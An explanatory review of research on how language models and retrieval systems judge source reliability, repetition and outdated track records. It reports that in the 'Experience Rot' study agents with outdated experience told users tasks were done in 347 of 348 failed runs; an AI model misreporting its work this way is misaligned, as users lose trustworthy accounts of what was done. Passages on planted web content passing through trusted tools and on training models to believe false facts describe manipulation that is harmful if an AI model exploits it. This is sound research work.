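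The variety of users' messages in records of real conversations fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. A new version may also change who uses the model and for what, so this is weak evidence for the loop.

In this simple model, the AI could prevent the double counting by leaving a user's own contribution out of the estimate it sends her. A real language model can't easily do that, because its weights don't record which information came from whom.

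### Do people discount dependent witnesses?

The users in this model never learn that the AI's estimate depends on their own. An experiment in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) suggests that people do adjust when someone tells them that sources are connected. The 100 participants first put the probability of a stock market crash within six months at 0.29 on average. That average rose to 0.65 after three economists had each said they were certain of a crash.

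The participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. When the school had an excellent reputation, the participants' average belief fell to 0.55. When it had a bad one, their belief fell to 0.32, close to where it had started. In a second scenario, about salmon numbers in Norway, belief fell less, from 0.81 to 0.78 and 0.64 respectively.

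The result for the good school is the better evidence that people discount dependent sources. News of a bad school is a reason to doubt even a single economist, so it would lower belief even if the economists were independent. Madsen and colleagues also didn't ask how likely an unreliable economist was to predict a crash by chance, which their formula requires, so they couldn't calculate how far belief should have fallen. Sharing a school is a weaker connection than copying, where the second and third reports should add no evidence.

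Outside an experiment, nobody points out that sources are connected. A person or an AI system has to find the connection before giving the sources less weight, and a language model that finds it may or may not do so.

### Recording where a claim came from

To avoid counting copies as evidence, a system would have to record when each report first appeared, where its claim came from, and whether it added a new observation. Here is how that record might look for five reports of a bridge closure.

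| Report | First appeared | Where it got the claim | New observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 3 March | A reporter read the county's notice | Yes |
| Regional news site | 4 March | Reprinted the newspaper's story | No |
| Wikipedia article | 6 March | Cites the regional site | No |
| AI-written encyclopedia | 9 March | No source, but worded like Wikipedia | Probably not |
| Radio station | 10 March | Phoned the county's engineer | Yes |

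With a prior of 0.2 and reports that are each 90% accurate, counting all five gives a probability above 0.9999. Counting only the two observations gives 0.95. Even that may be too high, because both observations depend on the county. If the county changes its plans or has made a mistake in them, the newspaper and the radio station will both be wrong.

The radio station may have phoned the engineer only because it saw the newspaper's story, but its report still counts as evidence because the engineer could have denied the story. If the newspaper turns out to have invented the notice, the system can also discount the three reports that depend on it.

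Formats for parts of such a record already exist. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (2010) lets publishers state in machine-readable form that one work cites another, so a program can draw a network like Greenberg's. But a link between two whole papers doesn't show which claim the citation supports. *Micropublications* (2014) proposes a more detailed format that lets authors cite a single claim and link it to the data and methods behind it.

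On the open web, most of this information is missing. Journalists who take a fact from Wikipedia seldom cite it. Many pages have no date or show only the date of the latest change. The earliest copy a search finds may not be the first. Publishers are also blocking some of the archives that could show the order in which copies appeared.

Sources may also share an origin that is not public. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments' agencies appeared to have evidence about Iraqi weapons. The chairman of a US Senate inquiry later said that a single informant, code-named Curveball, had provided 98% of the assessment of whether Iraq had biological weapons. Comparing published reports could not have revealed this reliance on one informant.

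When the system doesn't know where a report came from, it has to guess the probability, *c*, that the report was copied. If it guesses too low, a rumour on many websites will look well confirmed. If it assumes that every later report is a copy, three independent reports will leave its confidence at 0.69 when it should be 0.995. Reading the county's notice would help more than finding ten more articles about the bridge, but for many claims no such original document is online.

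## Experiments on how language models weigh sources

When two sources disagree about whether a bridge will close, a language model has to choose an answer or report the conflict. Its prompt may contain each source's name, track record and origin, but the model might not use this information. To test whether it does, researchers change one piece of information about a source, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the model's answers change.

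### Which sources models prefer by default

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The sources given for the tables were also invented, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

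The researchers measured a model's preference for the source of answer A as

P(model answers A, with sources named) − P(model answers A, with no sources).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when the prompt names no sources. If this rises to 0.70 when the prompt attributes A to a government agency and B to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Models tend to favour one position, either the first table or the second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

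All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to a fact without one. Eleven of them preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This ranking is a reasonable starting point for sources with no track record, but it can go wrong when an institution changes, as the CDC did on vaccines.

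Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for this test. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction from its choices.

### One source saying the same thing twice

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| What the model saw from social media | Average change in preference |
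|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table crediting both users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user and the second added no evidence. Repeating the text influenced the models much more than adding a second user's name.

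Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success when they also trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They trained a copy of it to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once, and told it to consider credibility. In the comparison between a government agency and a claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The improvement carried over to types of source that were not in the training examples, which had used only newspapers and private individuals.

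The training makes a model's preferences more stable but not more accurate. A model that wrongly favours a captured agency would continue to do so. Deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in this test. On the web, however, copies often differ in wording, and a program that deletes everything similar may remove independent reports. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so current models that reason at length may be less affected by repetition.

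### Preferences for real publishers and websites

Language models learn preferences among real sources during training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by showing them items with the same meaning under different source names and asking which was better. Most of the models were small. The larger ones had stronger preferences and largely agreed with one another.

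Some preferences depended sensibly on the topic. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% for computer vision papers. Other preferences depended on wording. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in 53% under its handle on X. Some models also responded differently when a source's age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as the equivalent number of years. In a test with real news articles, instructions to disregard the source mostly failed.

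A preference for one publisher can lead to a worse answer only when the sources differ in content, as they do in a real search. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers also showed each list of results in several orders, so that every item appeared once in every position.

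They then compared pairs in which one item met exactly one fewer requirement than the other, and counted cases where the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the model tended to avoid, the model selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so only 2% of the time. When both items came from neutral websites, it did so 19% of the time. These are medians across models and types of search.

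A website's name affected which items models chose. When Song and colleagues put a preferred website's name on an item and left the rest unchanged, models selected it more often than when it carried the name of a website they avoided. Hiding the names weakened the preferences. Models may also prefer a well-known hotel site for advantages that the list of requirements missed, such as easier refunds.

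Another of their experiments shows how training can create such a preference. Models trained on pairs of better and worse items learned to prefer the source that more often supplied the better item. A preference learned this way resembles a track record without dates. If a preferred website later changes hands, the preference will remain until someone retrains the model or supplies newer information in the prompt.

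### Recognising a better track record without using it

A track record in the prompt could correct these default preferences, if models used it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one part, two sources supported opposite answers. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records and changed nothing else. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which answer it would choose.

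The counting formula from the beta reputation system gives these sources reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. A report from the second source is then no better than a coin toss, so if the two answers were equally likely at the start, the first source's answer has a probability of 0.8. A model that followed this reasoning would always choose the answer from the source with the better record, so its answer would change whenever the researchers swapped the records.

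The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share of answers.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
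| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better record, but swapping the records had no effect on its answers. A developer who only asked it which source was more reliable would conclude that it handled track records very well.

GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the records were swapped, but it hardly responded to whether the reports came from separate observations or the same one. GPT-5.4 did the opposite. GPT-6 Sol can use independence in some cases, however. When Zhang and colleagues compared two speakers passing on one observation with two passing on separate observations in a separate test, its answers changed by 42.3 points. In the main test, the sources' records changed its answers by 94.3 points, which left little room for anything else to change them.

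Models also sometimes distinguished between sources with the same record. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-6 Sol identified the records as equal 99% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 4.3% of the time. An AI system that asks a model to rank its sources may therefore get a ranking that the evidence doesn't support.

Part of the gap between recognising a source's record and using it comes from the instructions. The researchers tried several additions to the prompt on three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, which didn't reveal the answer, then raised the effect by another 39.2 points in the first model and 47.2 in the second, to about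 65 in both.

The rule did not make the third model, Qwen3.5-9B, use track records; the effect stayed below one point throughout. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule also reduced the influence of when an event happened by 11.8 points, though this influence remained greater than with the original prompt. Since the time of an event helps a model tell a current fact from an outdated one, developers who add such a rule should test for this side effect.

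### How far a stated accuracy moves an answer

A prompt can also state a source's accuracy as a percentage, which makes it possible to calculate how far the model's answer should move. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with questions that had four possible answers. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If it suggests an answer, the likelihood ratio for that answer is

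r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

At an accuracy of 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should not change the odds. A suggestion from a source with 95% accuracy should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 57, while one from a source with 5% accuracy should divide them by about 6, a 361-fold difference in effect.

The researchers tested two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, sampling 200 answers per question for each stated accuracy. The effect differed by a factor of only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right. Both moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence that was stated directly, but they failed to infer that a suggestion from a very inaccurate source is also evidence against the answer.

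Warnings only partly reduced a source's influence. A suggestion that the prompt attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.6 on average. A suggestion from "my dog" multiplied them by at least seven.

These two models are far smaller than the ones most people use. The four frontier models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* did respond to a source's stated accuracy, but the experiment didn't measure whether they adjusted by the right amount. It also compared claims from the user with claims from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy. Half of the claims would have corrected an error by the model, and the other half were wrong.

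Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many good corrections. Similarly, instructing models to resist the user's mistaken beliefs also made them less willing to accept what other sources told them.

The two tendencies may have a common cause inside the models. In each of two small open models, the researchers identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Making a model more sceptical in general is therefore a poor way to protect it from bad sources, because the model may also ignore news that a source's reliability has changed.

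### Deciding when to check

A model that isn't sure about a source can often check it, at a cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studied this in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions. The model worked with imperfect partners and chose whether to rely on them, check them, help them or do the work another way. The instructions gave the costs and the rules that determined whether partners succeeded, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

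GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. Each model played each scenario only once, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest is too large to be mostly luck.

Many of the mistakes were unnecessary checks. In one group of scenarios, the model could test either of two partners before starting work, and one of the partners might later be replaced. Testing was not worth its cost in 32 of these scenarios, but the seven models bought 108 tests in them, all but one on the partner that would not change. Testing that partner is attractive because the result stays valid, but it is worthwhile only if the result could improve later decisions by enough to cover the cost. In one scenario, six models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss from later mistakes by only 0.046. Of the 108 tests,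 61 would not have been worth running even if they had been free.

Models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser would show the model whether that adviser was right, while reserving both would show only whether at least one route had worked. Over all three steps, relying on one adviser had the lower expected cost, 8.681 compared with 9.282.

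Paying more at first to learn about a partner was the better plan in 15 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. But seven related scenarios offered the same information through a separate audit, and Sonnet 5 bought a useful audit in all seven. It seems to have judged the value of an explicit check better than the value of what it could learn while working.

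On 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would calculate. The results were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Even a perfect tracking algorithm would therefore not guarantee good decisions, because the model receiving its estimates could still use them badly.

### When experience goes out of date

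The experiments so far don't require a model to build up a source's track record over a long period. Zhang and colleagues put the sources' histories in the prompt, Guo and colleagues state the sources' accuracy in a sentence, and Chu and Huang explain in advance how a partner might change. The runs include at most three decisions about the same partner. Many of the sources are invented, which prevents a model from relying on what it already knows but also removes clues such as a new owner or the dismissal of an editor. An AI agent at work may have to notice for itself, over hundreds of steps, that a source it has used successfully has changed.

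In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by letting agents gather their own experience. Six models first completed a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program. The researchers then changed one detail of the tool without telling the models. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name, but it stored the event without participants.

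The researchers compared agents with no experience, agents whose experience was still valid, and agents whose experience was out of date. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. When the documentation did explain it, agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and those with outdated experience in only 26–49%. Some agents with outdated experience used the old field name even though the new one was in the tool description.

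The main reason was that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% of them searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user at the end that the task was done.

Announcing the update to the agents barely helped. They mostly repeated what had worked before. Checking the stored result afterwards worked, but it required more than twice as many calls to the model.

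In this experiment, the agents' knowledge of how to use the tools became outdated, as a correct page about last year's tax rate does, but the tools themselves did not become less reliable. The study still gives a reason to be cautious about tests that use histories written by researchers, because a model that does well with a tidy history in its prompt may do much worse with its own. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included one checking step, the agents copied that step too, and most of the problem disappeared.

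### When a source changes without notice

In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a partner's reliability changes. Four agents played 11 games in which they had to combine their answers to escape from a room. Three were copies of the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. Nobody announced the scripted teammate's mistakes, so the others had to infer them from conflicting answers or a failed escape. The study tested six models and compared each with a version that had no memory of earlier games.

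Four of the six models learned to trust a teammate that was always right. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it. When the teammate made a mistake in the first game and none afterwards, Opus 4.6 averaged 2.1 checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.2 checks with or without the first-game mistake, so an early mistake didn't always have a lasting effect.

The timing of mistakes mattered too. When the teammate made two mistakes in a row at the start, Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the two mistakes came far apart, the share was only 24%, about the same as after a single mistake. Chen notes that counting mistakes alone wouldn't produce this difference. But a hidden Markov model also reacts more strongly to errors that come close together, so the models' behaviour may have been partly sensible. Each condition had only five to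 ten runs.

Frequent checking didn't keep agents safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly six checks per game even with a perfect teammate, and it had the worst results in every scenario where the teammate made mistakes. The game eliminated an agent at random whenever nobody attempted to escape, and these eliminations caused 99% of Gemini's deaths. More checking might have helped if the game had penalized delay differently.

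*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) has the longest runs with unannounced changes. Four models each worked through 90 turns of scheduling tasks with three groups of simulated tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. The model saw only whether each call had succeeded. For comparison, some runs had no change at turn 40 or turn 65.

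The table shows the share of turns on which each model completed its task after turn 40, when the second group was the working one.

| Model | No change | Back to the first group | Change to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the group that worked had never worked before. Models may have the same problem with a source that has improved after a long run of failures.

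GPT-5.5 did well mostly by calling several groups on the same turn. Even when nothing changed, only about half of its calls went to the group that worked. Calling several groups is a good strategy with tools that report success or failure, since one working call is enough. It would be much less useful with newspapers, because a model that reads three conflicting reports doesn't get a message telling it which one is true.

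Ye then told the models to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Each model's score is the product of the shares of its calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, so a model gets a high score only if it adapts every time. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It made little difference to the other two models.

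The instruction suits tools that either always work or always fail. If a model applied it to a newspaper that is right 95% of the time, about one report in 20 would lead the model to abandon the newspaper, even if the newspaper's reliability had not changed. In effect, the model would be using a forgetting factor close to zero.

None of these experiments tests a gradual decline, or a fall such as the newspaper's from 95% to 60%, where a single error proves little. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability probabilistic in future tests. The existing design would be long enough for a first attempt, because its periods after turn 15 last 25 turns each. If the model could check one report per turn, an exponential average with λ = 0.95 would fall from 0.95 to about 0.70 in that time. The newspaper's reader can rarely check reports that quickly, so a realistic test would also have to delay the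 answers or omit most of them.

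## Tests of AI systems that estimate source reliability

A developer can have a separate program, rather than the language model, estimate each source's reliability. The program then uses the estimate to decide what the model reads or how much each source's answer counts. Several research groups have built such systems, and most report better answers. But in most of their tests, the researchers invented the unreliable sources.

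### Cross-checking sources without an answer key

Ordinary retrieval picks the documents that best match a question, whoever published them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that keeps each source's documents separate. Before anyone uses it, it estimates every source's reliability with a form of truth discovery:

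1. It turns claims in the documents into questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
2. A language model answers each question once per source, reading only that source's documents. If they contain nothing relevant, it should answer "I don't know".
3. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights. Answers with the same meaning count as one answer.
4. Each source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". With N sources, its new voting weight is Nw − 1.
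5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the program works down the list from the most reliable source, stops once four sources have given an answer, and takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question was when a television series would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The two that gave November 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48. The one that gave November 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the program chose its answer, which was correct.

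With 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources whether or not they had an answer.

Another program checks that each answer follows from the source's documents. Without this check, a small Llama model given irrelevant documents answered 26% of one set of trivia questions correctly from memory, which would credit the source with the model's knowledge. The check reduced that figure to 4%.

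For their hardest test, Hwang and colleagues created nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

| Sources that are right only 10% of the time | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
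| 4 of 9 | 46% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 of 9 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| 7 of 9 | 29% | 33% | 56% | 56% |

The system could identify two good sources among seven bad ones without an answer key because each bad source chose independently among nine wrong answers. When two bad sources both answered, they agreed only about 10% of the time, while two good ones agreed about 81% of the time. If the questions had been yes-or-no, the seven bad sources would have agreed with one another 82% of the time and won most votes, so the system would have rated them about 90% reliable. The same would happen if seven websites copied one false story.

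Samani and Atkeson give a similar warning about language models that check one another, and recommend measuring each model's errors against a trusted reference. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a check that could help with copies by tracing sources to their origins and treating those with a shared origin as dependent evidence.

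Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on three real sources, using Google News to check each claim.

| Source | Claims | True share | Estimated share | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17% | 18% | 95% |
| Politician B | 104 | 61% | 54% | 93% |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 74% | 66% | 80% |

The politicians' figures don't measure their overall honesty, because the claims came from PolitiFact, which picks statements that need checking. The result for the news account is less impressive than it looks, since calling every post true would have been right 74% of the time. Hwang and colleagues attribute the weak result to a shortage of other reports on such recent events. A method based on agreement may therefore underrate a source that reports news first, or a local newspaper that covers meetings no one else attends.

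### Learning from feedback

Another way to get a track record is to ask users whether the answers were right. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives every source a starting score of 10. Each source that supplied documents gains points after a correct answer, according to how much its documents contributed, and loses points after a wrong one. A public ledger records the changes so that nobody can secretly alter a score.

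Researchers tested one system with six copies of a document collection, replacing between 0% and 100% of the words in the correct answers with random ones. The system learned to prefer the clean copy, whose share of use rose from about 40% to over 80%. With a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 31% to between 43% and 50%, depending on how the system measured each document's contribution.

Users will rate only a small fraction of documents, however. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread the feedback through links between documents. Two documents get a supporting link if they come from the same source or a language program finds that they agree, and a contradicting link if it finds that they conflict. The system then chooses trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that make this total as small as possible:

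sum over supporting pairs of w(τᵢ − τⱼ)²

+ sum over contradicting pairs of w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)²

+ sum over rated documents of (τᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here w is the confidence in a link, and y is close to 1 for a document that users marked reliable and close to 0 for one they marked unreliable. Suppose a user approves document A, B supports A, and C contradicts B. If y is exactly 1 for A, the total is zero when A and B score 1 and C scores 0, so one rating determines all three scores.

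Li and Chen added false documents to three collections and simulated feedback on 30% of the documents. The share of true documents among the five the model read rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. In one comparison, the model answered 31% of questions correctly without feedback, 36% when feedback affected only the rated documents, and 49% when it also spread through the links.

Part of this gain comes from how Li and Chen built the sources. Two of the three collections had no source information, so they assigned true documents to one set of invented sources and false documents to another. Each invented source was therefore entirely right or entirely wrong, and one accurate rating was enough to show which. Without the invented source links, accuracy in the same comparison was 44%, still well above 36%.

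### Describing the publisher to the model

The systems described so far reduce a source to a number, whereas a media background check is a short text about a publisher's owners, funding, biases and failed fact-checks. Michael Schlichtkrull proposed having language models write these checks in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024). The facts he tested for included who owns or has bought an outlet, so a background check could alert a model to a new owner.

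In 2025, Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether information about source reliability helps AI systems when real web pages disagree. They collected 611 yes-or-no questions about claims that some pages supported and others denied. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of them, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. Macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two answers, is therefore a better measure than accuracy.

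| How the system used the publisher's rating | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Macro F1 | Mistral: accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.4% | 66.1 | 77.6% | 70.8 |
| To rank passages | 67.8% | 62.8 | 75.1% | 67.8 |
| As text beside each passage | 73.2% | 68.0 | 79.9% | 73.1 |

Giving the models the description as text helped a little, but using a credibility score to rank passages made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible publishers don't always have the most relevant passages, and that reducing the description to a single score loses much of its information. Removing pages that contain a false claim can also remove context the model needs to judge that claim.

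Models may have little information about a publisher. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) had eight models write background checks on 200 news outlets, first without reference documents and then with access to 21,921 web documents. It compared the results with entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. No model reproduced more than 30% of the facts in those entries, and the documents raised the figure by at most three percentage points.

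Background checks on local papers were the least informative. The researchers graded a sample by hand, and 71% of the checks on its 34 local papers scored no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One check noted that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which is weak evidence of reliability if few fact-checkers read the paper.

### Memory that stores probabilities

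A system with a long-term memory also needs a way to handle new reports that contradict stored ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* tests a memory called Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule.

On 385 questions about long conversations, Bayesian updating did no better than keeping the latest value. An AI judge accepted 70% of answers with Bayesian updating and 72% without it. The conversations rarely contained conflicting claims of different quality, and the system treated every statement as equally reliable. In that case, the update mostly follows whichever value is recent or frequent.

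The developer then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" scored high and "I think" scored low. On 48 invented scenarios in which confident speakers were usually right, Nous always gave the current value. Keeping the latest value gave the right answer 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements did so 90% of the time. In another 12 scenarios, the confident statements were false and the hedged ones true, and Nous got every one wrong.

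Anyone who writes a false statement can make it sound confident. False claims written in an authoritative style received an average reliability of 0.96. The paper therefore caps each statement's reliability by its provenance:

reliability = the lower of the channel's rating and the wording's rating.

With web pages rated 0.2, even 50 false statements could not displace a belief based on four trusted statements. The protection failed once the channel's rating rose above about 0.55 because of how the update rule uses ratings. When a fact has two possible values, a statement with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it reports by r/(1 − r). At 0.2, this multiplier is one quarter, so each web page made the value it reported less believable, whether that value was true or false. When true corrections came through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A page that might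 be planted should have a multiplier near 1, so that it has little or no effect on the belief.

The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on the false web content, because the content then carried the tool's high rating. To prevent this, a system must keep the original source's low rating attached to the content. The labelled store in *Ask, Forget, Repair* does this for notes made after reading an outside document.

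Nous also lets old beliefs fade. If a fact has n possible values and nothing has updated it for t days, each probability becomes

λᵗ × old probability + (1 − λᵗ)/n.

With two possible values and λ = 0.99, a probability of 0.95 falls to about 0.73 after 69 days. Each kind of fact can have its own λ, since some facts, such as a person's employer, change more often than others. The conversation tests never triggered this fading, so the paper has no evidence on whether it helps.

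### Reputations learned in training

A model can also learn during training which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained models on statements that carried one label if true and another if false. They then trained the models on new statements with the same labels. The models absorbed more from new statements with the label that had marked true ones, although nothing in the second stage showed which label to trust. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that when useful documents were mixed with junk, models stored more knowledge from the useful ones if each document began with its web domain.

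Later work makes it less likely that web addresses help by conveying a source's reputation. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Topic labels gave no such speed-up, which conflicts with the earlier finding that they worked about as well as addresses. *Beyond URLs* (2025) may explain the difference, because it found that detailed quality scores also helped but coarse labels did not. The amount of detail in a label may matter more than whether it names a source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels can make a model worse at tasks with short prompts.

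Telling a model that a training document is false does not reliably stop the model from believing it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers put a notice on training documents saying that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Models recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked about them directly, but training on them still increased the models' belief in the documents' claims.

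Training can also make a model rely too heavily on a label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studied models trained to accept statements inside a special tag. The trained models still held to false statements from the tag after two rebuttals in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Anyone who can put text inside the tag benefits from this reliance, much as a newspaper's new owner benefits from the trust readers already have in its name.

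A reputation learned in training is only as current as the training data, and further training may not correct it. If a model already treats the woman's newspaper as reliable, training it on the March articles could make the problem worse, because the model might learn their claims more readily under the familiar address. Adding the year to each address might help the model separate the two periods, but it wouldn't account for a sale after the model's last training run.

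### What each system would do after the newspaper's sale

None of the retrieval or memory systems above was tested on a source whose reliability changed, but their formulas show roughly what would happen. Suppose again that the paper's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%.

| System | Date kept with the estimate | Separate estimates by topic | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | None | No | Cross-checking recent articles |
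| Lu and colleagues | Time of the last update | No | Users reporting wrong answers |
| Li and Chen | None | No, but each document has its own score | Feedback on new articles, or contradictions |
| Background checks | Only if the text gives one | Only if the text mentions them | A web page about the sale |
| Nous | Time since each belief last changed | No | Someone lowering the channel's rating |

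RA-RAG detects a change in a source's reliability only when it is run again. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this and give a hacked account as an example of a change it could miss. Estimating 1,000 sources took under 15 hours on one graphics processor, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than old articles. If nine tenths of the newspaper's stored articles date from before the sale, a new estimate from a random sample would still be about 92%. Fifty questions about recent articles would show the decline clearly if enough other sources covered the same events.

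Lu and colleagues' running total could react even more slowly. If every answer counts for one point, a source that has been right in 950 of 1,000 answers has a score of 910. If its accuracy then falls to 60%, its score keeps rising because it still gains more points than it loses. A new source that is right 95% of the time would need about 1,300 answers to catch up, even if the system used both equally often. A forgetting factor would avoid this.

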